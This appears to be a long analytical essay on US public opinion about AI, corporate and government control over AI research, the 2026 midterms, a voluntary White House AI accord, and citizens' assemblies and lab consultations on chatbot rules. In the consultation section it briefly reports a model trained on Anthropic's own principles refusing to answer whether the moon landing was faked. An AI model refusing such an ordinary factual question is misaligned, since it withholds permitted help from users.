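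Some of these differences probably do reflect knowledge. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers' jobs, perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. They were also slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information, so they weren't optimistic about everything.

But experts also have different interests from the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many experts work in the industry. Her interviewer added that people who thought AI would do harm might never have entered the field. The question about personal benefit is a particularly poor test of knowledge, because both groups could be right. A highly paid AI researcher and a translator whose rates are falling could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers.

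Experts also disagree among themselves, and differences in knowledge don't obviously explain why. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company employees may have seen safety work that outsiders haven't, or they may be inclined to think well of their employers. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

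In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters' reputations depend on accurate predictions about many subjects, not on AI doing well, so their optimism counts against the view that experts are optimistic only because they earn their living from AI. It doesn't prove that knowledge makes people optimistic, since superforecasters may also be richer and more confident about the future than most people. The survey's public respondents aren't typical either. They answer long surveys about AI, and a far larger share of them were positive than in Pew's sample.

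People with similar expectations can still want different policies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030, economic growth of about 2.5% a year, and a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups.

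Economists and the public differed much more on policy than in their economic forecasts. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted measures and the broader ones. Because the two groups' forecasts were close, a mistaken picture of AI's effects can't be the main reason the public disagreed with economists. The disagreement may have other causes that more information about AI wouldn't change. Economists may know more about the costs of a job guarantee, and they may also worry less about unemployment because few of them expect to need the guarantee.

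### Whether ignorance discredits the public's preferences

Ignorance about AI matters only if learning the facts would change what a person wants. Someone who opposes AI in hospitals because she thinks chatbots read from a script might well change her mind after learning how they work. Someone who opposes superintelligence because he doesn't want a company to gamble with his children's lives has no such reason to reconsider, even if he is also wrong about how AI works.

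By this standard, people's forecasts deserve less weight than their preferences. The public's expectations about AGI and day-long tasks are inconsistent, which makes them a poor basis for economic planning. Support for government action looks more robust. Most people still wanted it after reading an optimistic speech, and most of Pew's experts also worried more about too little regulation than too much. The evidence that opposition to superintelligence would persist if people knew more is weaker, because it comes from a quiz with a questionable answer key. Still, high scorers were more opposed than low scorers to developing it before it is safe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the opposition.

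Many people also haven't made up their minds. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of Americans weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, and Yam compares them to undecided voters. If a pollster pushes such people to choose, their answers may change before the next big news story, which is a good reason to repeat polls and offer "not sure" as an option. Being undecided doesn't mean they would side with the labs once they had thought about it.

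Americans seem to want the future debate about AI policy to consider both the science and the public's values. Eom and colleagues asked what share of the debate should focus on each, and the average answer was 57% for the science and 42% for values.

Voters can't get some of the relevant facts, because a company can test a model internally for months before anyone outside hears about it. If a company held back its best model for six months while the length of the tasks AI can finish doubled every 3.6 months, that model could handle tasks about three times as long as those the public has seen AI finish. METR sometimes tests a model before most people can use it, as it did with the preview of Mythos, but only if the company allows it. Even a voter who read everything published about AI would be out of date, as would a computer science professor without access to the labs.

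It would be unfair for a company to keep its progress secret and then dismiss the public as uninformed. If voters know too little to judge, companies should tell them more by publishing test results and plans before decisions are final.

Whoever informs the public also gains some power over its opinions. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who read the pessimistic speech were about 9 points more likely to want intervention than those who read the optimistic one, so neither the labs nor their opponents should write the only account that voters read. A few paragraphs in an online survey teach people very little, but people who spend several days questioning experts from different sides may change their minds much more, or find better reasons for what they already thought.

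## Who sets the direction of AI research now, and whether it matches what people want

Even a well-informed public can change AI research only if its opinions reach people with the power to change it. In the United States, the leaders of a few companies and the investors and suppliers they rely on hold most of that power.

### How a research priority gets set

OpenAI's leaders chose to pursue an automated AI researcher and didn't need a licence to do so. The US government gets involved, if at all, after a company has decided what to build and built it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that this review is voluntary and that the final version of the order shortened it from 90 days to 30.

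Company leaders do have to persuade investors. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). To earn its owners 5% a year at that price, the company would eventually need annual profits of about $70 billion. Modest tools for a few professions probably wouldn't earn that much, so the valuation gives the company a reason to build systems that can do a large share of paid work. Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who think that risk is too high can decline to buy the shares, but they and everyone else will still be exposed to it.

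Companies also have to secure chips and data centres, often years ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this favours the companies already in the lead. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. Large customers therefore influence research, even if they don't intend to. If businesses pay most for AI that can program, a lab has the motive and the money to make its next model better at programming.

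Nvidia, the main chip supplier, also has political influence. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told White House officials that Trump needed to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws, according to Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*. Shortly afterwards, Trump signed an executive order attacking states that were enacting AI rules.

Public funders have far less to spend than companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on its AI lab DeepMind alone. That comparison is several years old, and in October 2026 Meta announced a plan to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. This is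 more than 60 times the federal figure, although Meta will probably spend much of it on data centres that also serve customers, and federal funding may have risen. Even if it had quadrupled to $6 billion, the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking would be five times as much.

Universities have also fallen behind in computing power. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). A public pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, which is about a 64-fold increase over two and a half years. Academics can still study whatever they like, as Polanyi wanted,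 but few can afford the computing power to check a frontier lab's claims about its own models.

Public funders look much more important when papers are counted instead of models. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded only 9% of AI research at top conferences in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998, and that public and non-profit institutions were the main supporters. Both counts can be right, because public money still pays for many of the ideas in AI, while companies decide which of them to develop into the most capable systems, and how fast. Companies also take part in public programmes. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, reports that when the Trump administration told the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI, its first official meeting on the order was with 24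 technology companies.

### What workers want and what start-ups build

Companies could be building what people want even if nobody makes them. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University tested this for paid work in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs, such as analysing a loan applicant's finances, by how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might cost them their job. A group of 52 AI experts then rated how well current AI could do each of the 844 tasks. Combining the two ratings gives four zones:

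| | AI can already do the task | AI can't yet do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green Light": ready to deploy | "R&D Opportunity": worth researching |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red Light": proceed with caution | "Low Priority": little reason to work on it |

On average, workers were positive (a score above 3) about automating 46.1% of the tasks, but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Ratings of how much workers wanted a task automated correlated only weakly with ratings of AI's ability to do it (0.17).

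The researchers looked at start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor, to find out what developers were working on. A language model matched each company's description to tasks on the list, sometimes to several. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers didn't want automation.

The 41% may be somewhat better than chance. Workers gave 53.9% of the tasks a score of 3 or less, so if the zones divide at that score, start-ups picking tasks at random would choose unwanted ones about 54% of the time. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. Start-ups apparently neither favor nor much avoid the work people want to keep.

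Research papers on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, matched workers' wishes better because they were more concentrated in the R&D Opportunity zone. But AI researchers seem to write mostly about automating work like their own. The three tasks with the most papers, over 1,100 each, were all tasks done by computer scientists and programmers.

The ratings are fairly rough. The survey collected 7,016 ratings before the researchers removed occupations with too few participants, so each task had at most about eight on average. About 87% of tasks had average ratings between 2 and 4, close enough to the middle that a few different respondents could have moved many of them into another zone. The researchers also recruited workers through LinkedIn and two websites for online work, whose users may be more comfortable with AI than most people.

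A bigger problem for research direction is that start-ups mostly build products on models that frontier labs have already developed. A lab can't easily make its model better at writing tedious reports without also making it better at writing novels. The four zones could help a start-up choose a product, or an employer decide what to automate, but they don't show a lab how to build a general system that does only the unwanted work. If the labs achieve AGI, every computer task that workers want to keep will be in the Red Light zone.

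### Whether AI is reaching the enjoyable work

In Shao's survey, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, so AI that did the drudgery would suit them well. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs that AI may be doing nearly the opposite, although people tend to assume that it will take over drudgery first.

In one study, 202 US workers rated 171 tasks for qualities such as happiness, creativity, freedom and contact with other people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then imitated workers and rated 10,131 tasks. The study used AI patents to identify tasks likely to be exposed to AI, meaning that current or near-term AI could do them or greatly speed them up. These tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom than tasks less likely to be exposed, which involved more empathy, face-to-face contact and relationship building.

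Using a model to stand in for workers is risky, and one of the checks on it is weaker than it looks. Adding GPT-4o's ratings to the human workers' ratings raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108. But when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer corresponded to the tasks, adding them still raised it by 0.079. Most of the improvement was therefore a statistical artefact, though the rest was too large to be due to chance.

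A better check, which repeated the analysis using only human ratings, gave the same result for six of the seven qualities that distinguished exposed tasks from the rest. The exception was creativity. The findings on happiness and freedom are therefore better supported than the claim that creative work is exposed to AI, but they come from a small set of tasks, some rated by only three people.

A job can also be exposed to AI without being replaced by it. An architect who uses AI to try twenty layouts in an afternoon may enjoy her job more, while one whose employer wants only the AI's first layout may enjoy it less. The patents don't show which of these cases applies to a given job.

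Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what AI for these tasks should be like. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while workers wanted AI that was straightforward, tolerant and practical. This suggests that people who build workplace software can misjudge what its users want, even when they use AI every week themselves. Most of the developers were ordinary software, data and IT engineers, so the results don't show what people at frontier labs think.

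### Distrust of companies and doubts about government

Few Americans are content to leave these choices to the companies. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much," and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

In May, two-thirds of Americans also thought that U.S. government policies certainly or probably wouldn't ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Most Democrats and independents agreed, while Republicans were divided.

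Most people want more regulation of AI, although distrust of government could be a reason to want less. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little. Of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% also said too little, so support for regulation doesn't come only from people who dislike AI. If opinion changed little between the two surveys, at least roughly a third of Americans must think the government should do more but won't do it properly.

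Like "too fast" in the polls on pace, "too little" is too vague to show support for any particular law. But if elections turned public opinion on AI directly into policy, such a large majority from both parties would be unlikely to stay dissatisfied for long.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

People vote for Congress on many issues, from petrol prices to war, so opinion on AI influences the result only if some people base their vote on it. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Suppose these voters choose a candidate on AI alone and split like the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents, with 65% wanting more regulation and 34% not. In every 100 votes, a candidate who supports more regulation would gain about four and one who opposes it about two. That two-point difference can change the result only in a close race.

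The economy was voters' top issue in the November 2026 exit polls, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This figure makes AI look far more important than Jain's 6% does, but voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named government corruption.

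Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, tried to influence the election results through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The donors' names and the amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

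| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised, and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in June. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". The network spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million to help him, so the amount of money can't fully explain his loss.

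In South Carolina, a Republican senator backed by industry money lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, 2026) report that a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the race. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

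Most voters never had to choose between the two positions. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, where far more people vote.

Democrats won control of Congress, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But the Democrats would probably have done well without this issue, because Trump was deeply unpopular. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition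 to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Opposition to data centres was not mainly about AI research either. When the survey researchers asked people to explain it in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Local opposition can still slow research, because labs need somewhere to put their chips, but companies can respond by moving. After the elections, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every large data centre company was considering whether to build outside the United States. Trump threatened to penalise companies that built abroad.

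Turning votes into law is harder still. A federal AI bill needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, the approval of the House and a president who doesn't veto it. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out the 60-vote requirement soon after the election. The network needs only 41 senators on its side to stop a bill.

### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, the president and the companies made an agreement of their own. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.)

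Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with Trump's AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea grew out of a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson. The two sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft to other executives. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Trump and the companies signed the pledge about a week after the dinner.

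Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Others attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

Each company that signed agreed to four kinds of control:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, for example for dangerous biological knowledge or attempts to hack other systems.
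2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outside auditor check it too.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

These commitments cover how carefully companies develop AI, but don't restrict which capabilities they pursue or how fast, so a company could build superintelligence next year and still comply fully. The companies will also meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so they will help write the rules their auditors apply. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it sets no penalties.

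The accord partly matches public opinion. Most Americans want safeguards, and outside auditors provide one if they do their job. But the accord is voluntary, while the 86% who told Quinnipiac University they supported independent safety standards wanted them to be mandatory.

Some officials had wanted a stronger option that summer, an independent body that would test advanced models before release, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea. In mid-August Zuckerberg told Trump by telephone that he opposed it, according to Politico reporting summarised in Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. His call may not have been decisive, since Trump's adviser David Sacks and Musk also favoured a voluntary arrangement. Still, Zuckerberg could object directly to the president and then draft the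 alternative.

None of these reports mentions any public consultation before the signing. On October 4 Trump set up a task force to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which is February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. On December 3 the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The standards are therefore due a day before the report that is meant to include the public's views.

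### Whether an elected government is input enough

A defender of the accord could reply that the public took part through the people it elected. Voters chose Trump in 2024, and Johnson also holds elected office. Presidents make many important decisions, including some about war, without consulting the public, and they couldn't respond to new dangers if every decision needed its own campaign. Deciding against strict regulation is also a legitimate policy. An elected government may think that the majority in a poll underestimates the harm of falling behind China, and voters who disagree can punish it in elections, the first of which came only five weeks after the signing.

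This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a referendum counts as democracy. It's also close to Himmelreich's recommendation to work through existing institutions. Many voters may not have had a clear preference for the government to follow. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 24% of Americans thought that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any issue.

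The argument works best when the government itself decides. Here the president praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and left most of the decisions to them. If one of them dismisses its auditor next year, it will break a promise but no law, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Voters may not even hear about the dismissal, because the auditors report to the board and the four commitments don't include publishing the results.

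Elections also give every citizen one vote, but access to the president between elections is very unequal. Any government has to talk to the companies it might regulate, since they know things that officials don't. It could also talk to the companies' critics and the public at the same stage, before anyone has agreed on a text.

The signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures, Crowell & Moring reports. A vote on it would put each member's position on record for voters to judge at the next election. Even if the bill passed, it would govern only how companies must control their most powerful models, and the companies would still choose what to build.

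## Consultations and citizens' assemblies on AI

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, which gave him a say in it. For people without that kind of access, reformers often suggest a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Several governments and universities have tried assemblies on AI, and AI companies have run quicker consultations online. Some of these covered how an AI model should behave, and others covered where society should use AI. A few reformers now want to ask the public how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI, or whether they should develop it at all.

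### How a citizens' assembly works

One of the newest assemblies on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

To recruit people for two weekends of discussion about AI, the organisers sent a questionnaire on the subject to 7,000 addresses that the Swiss statistics office had picked at random. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to take part, about 2.5% of those invited. These volunteers weren't quite typical even of the people who replied, since 49% of them had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% placed themselves well to the right in politics, compared with 11%.

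To correct for this, the organisers held a second draw that gave some volunteers a better chance than others. About 87 of the volunteers were graduates and 90 weren't. The final group of 40 had 15 graduates, so on average a graduate had about a 17% chance of a seat and everyone else had about 28%. The draw also balanced age, sex and political views. It couldn't balance traits that nobody had measured, such as interest in AI, and people who give up two weekends to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours of the same age and education.

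Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, then explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament talked about regulation and digital sovereignty, and more expert talks and questions followed on the second day.

Members spent most of the remaining time in small groups, where facilitators made sure everyone could speak. The groups suggested issues, which the whole assembly narrowed to eight and then to five. Each group drafted proposals on one issue. On the last day all 40 members debated the drafts, voted, and edited the final wording of 20 proposals together on a large screen.

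The authority that commissions an assembly should respond officially at the end, saying which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the rest. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, makes acting on the results one of its three stages. But no public authority commissioned the Swiss assembly, so none had to reply. EPFL promises only to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into future debates.

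The Swiss group was also small. Assemblies often have 100 to 150 members, which makes their results depend less on chance. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, about 7% of randomly chosen groups of 40 would still have a majority against it, compared with about 0.5% of groups of 150.

A deliberative poll works much like an assembly, but it ends with a questionnaire instead of joint recommendations. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion, so the organisers can measure how much their opinions have changed.

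### Mapping opinion online

Assemblies are slow and usually have no more than about 150 members. Opinion mapping involves more people by leaving out the expert evidence and the discussion. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried it on about 1,000 Americans. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the request was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

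1. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
3. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
4. Each statement received a score, and the researchers kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list of principles contained.
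5. Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and an otherwise identical model on its own list.

The score rewards agreement between the two groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to make the list. Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If everyone in A and 60% of B support a rule, it has 87% approval overall but scores only 0.60 and fails. A rule that 86% of each group supports has slightly lower overall approval, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

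*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. But a rule that 86% of both groups support still overrides the other 14%. The method protects those people only if they vote alike often enough for the software to treat them as a group.

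One of the ten teams that OpenAI paid to test similar methods found a minority of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every one of the team's sessions included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. The majority outvoted them each time.

The public's list and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories they tested, and did equally well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused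 to answer.

The participants were roughly representative of Americans who already knew something about generative AI. The researchers screened out everyone else after people in a trial run struggled with the task. At the time, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The screening probably improved the answers, but it excluded many people the technology would affect.

### What the labs did with the answers

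Anthropic used the public's list to train only a small test model. It later added one principle from the research, on respecting disability rights, to the list for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole list with a long document explaining the reasons behind Claude's values. The company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback while writing it, but doesn't mention a public consultation in its account of the process.

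The new format also makes this sort of public input harder to use. A thousand people can vote on short rules, and a company can add the winning ones to a list, but voting can't produce a long, coherent argument about when an AI should put safety before helpfulness. Anthropic could ask an assembly to read a draft and recommend changes, though that would take participants weekends rather than minutes.

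OpenAI's consultations have lasted longer. In 2023 it gave each of the ten teams $100,000, and in January 2024 it announced a team of its own to collect public input and use it in training. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of conspiracy theories.

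The 80% probably overstates how well the rulebook matches public opinion. OpenAI had trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences, so the model may sometimes have chosen what people tend to like instead of what the rules require. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of a chatbot writing erotica without thinking about children who might use it.

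After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from participants' answers, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the new wording reflected what they meant. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept public suggestions about the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec.

Meta's consultations were deliberative polls or close to it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the event. Meta held two more of these Community Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people from several countries, on subjects such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data.

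Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, thinks the labs have shown that consultation works and then failed to use it. She writes that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what its reach could support, and she calls Meta's later forums one-off pilots. The companies have moved slowly because no law or contract requires them to hold another consultation, though one is useful to them when it improves a product or their reputation.

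### Assemblies that advise governments

Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, while it was chairing meetings of European Union ministers. The organisers sent out 16,000 invitations and then chose 60 members at random (Agence Europe, 2024). The members met over three weekends and produced nine key messages for politicians and companies. One was that AI must assist people and not replace them (Bürgerrat, *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, 2024).

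The panel's members worried about AI's effect on the environment and about deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings. Press Club Brussels says that EU policy, including the new AI Act, didn't deal with either sufficiently. The EU had already negotiated the act when the panel first met, so the panel's advice came too late to change it.

Some panels have had narrower subjects. In late 2024, a citizens' jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In the US, Baobao Zhang helped to organise the Public Assembly on High Risk AI in 2023.

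The Swiss members asked for much more: a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit companies, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also said they didn't want an "all-AI" world and that everyone should be free to choose whether to use AI. As Ana the translator's case shows, individual choice can't easily guarantee that freedom, so the tax and the help for displaced workers may matter more.

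Most of the news in 2026 has been about proposed assemblies. In June an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee had already recommended one in its first report, among 85 proposals (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In Scotland that spring, 99 stakeholders, who were not a random sample of the public, attended a one-day event on AI, and the resulting report also called for an assembly (the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

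### Whether anyone has asked the public if AGI should exist

| Exercise | What participants could influence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | How a chatbot behaves |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | How chatbots treat people and their data |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | How Europe uses and governs AI |
| Irish citizens' jury, 2024 | AI in healthcare |
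| OpenAI's study, 2025 | How a chatbot behaves |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Any issue that the members chose |

None of these exercises asked whether companies should build AGI or superintelligence, and participants in Anthropic's could hardly have raised the question themselves. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because no rule for a chatbot could make it do so. They would presumably have removed "Don't build a more powerful AI" for the same reason.

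The Belgian panel came a little closer. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the panel's organisers, says members described what is and isn't desirable in the development of AI. Taken literally, their message on work would rule out trying to build systems that outperform people at most paid work. But it also treats a profound change in working life as certain and calls on workers, companies and unions to adapt.

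Members of the Swiss assembly chose their own issues, so they had the best opportunity to call for stopping or slowing the development of some kind of AI, but none of their five main issues was about this. They called for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously, which could mean that companies shouldn't build highly autonomous systems, or only that a human should make certain decisions, such as who gets a mortgage. They also asked for more public funding of AI research, so they had a view on the direction of research.

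This is surprising, because 63% of the people who returned the Swiss questionnaire were very concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. About 40% named preventing dangerous AI as one of their top two priorities for Swiss policy. Perhaps members lost interest in the subject once they understood AI better, or thought Switzerland could do nothing about it because the frontier labs are elsewhere. The talks may also have steered them towards other subjects. EPFL's summary of the evidence mentions energy, open models, Swiss projects, data security and regulation, but not the risk of losing control of AI.

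Both kinds of sponsor have reasons to avoid the question. A company is unlikely to pay to consult a thousand people who might tell it not to make its next product. Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland can ask, but they have no power over the American labs. An assembly in the United States would be much better placed, because it could send its recommendations to Congress, which has authority over most of the leading companies.

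The question wouldn't be especially hard to put to an assembly. Members could hear from people who want to build superintelligence soon, delay it or ban it, then choose between those policies. They would also have to say what they would do if China went ahead, a hard case that pollsters have mostly left out.

### How deliberation changes people's minds

Reading a few paragraphs about AI in a survey had small effects on people's opinions. Four days of talks and discussion seem to have a larger effect. At the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 of the 40 members gave their opinions in a questionnaire, and on average they viewed AI more favourably than before, a statistically significant change. But the assembly had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether members responded to the evidence, to the company of people who work on AI, or to enjoying the event.

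The members became more favourable to AI but still wanted companies to be regulated. Before the assembly, 70% of those who returned the questionnaire wanted strict public control of AI development. After it, the members called for new laws, audits and taxes.

Several of OpenAI's teams also found that views changed often, even from one day to the next. If those changes reflected new information, companies should consult people more often. But participants might equally have never thought about the subject and given whatever answer came to mind, in which case asking again would produce more noise. A deliberative poll with a comparison group could help distinguish the two, because the people who didn't deliberate would show how much answers change without deliberation.

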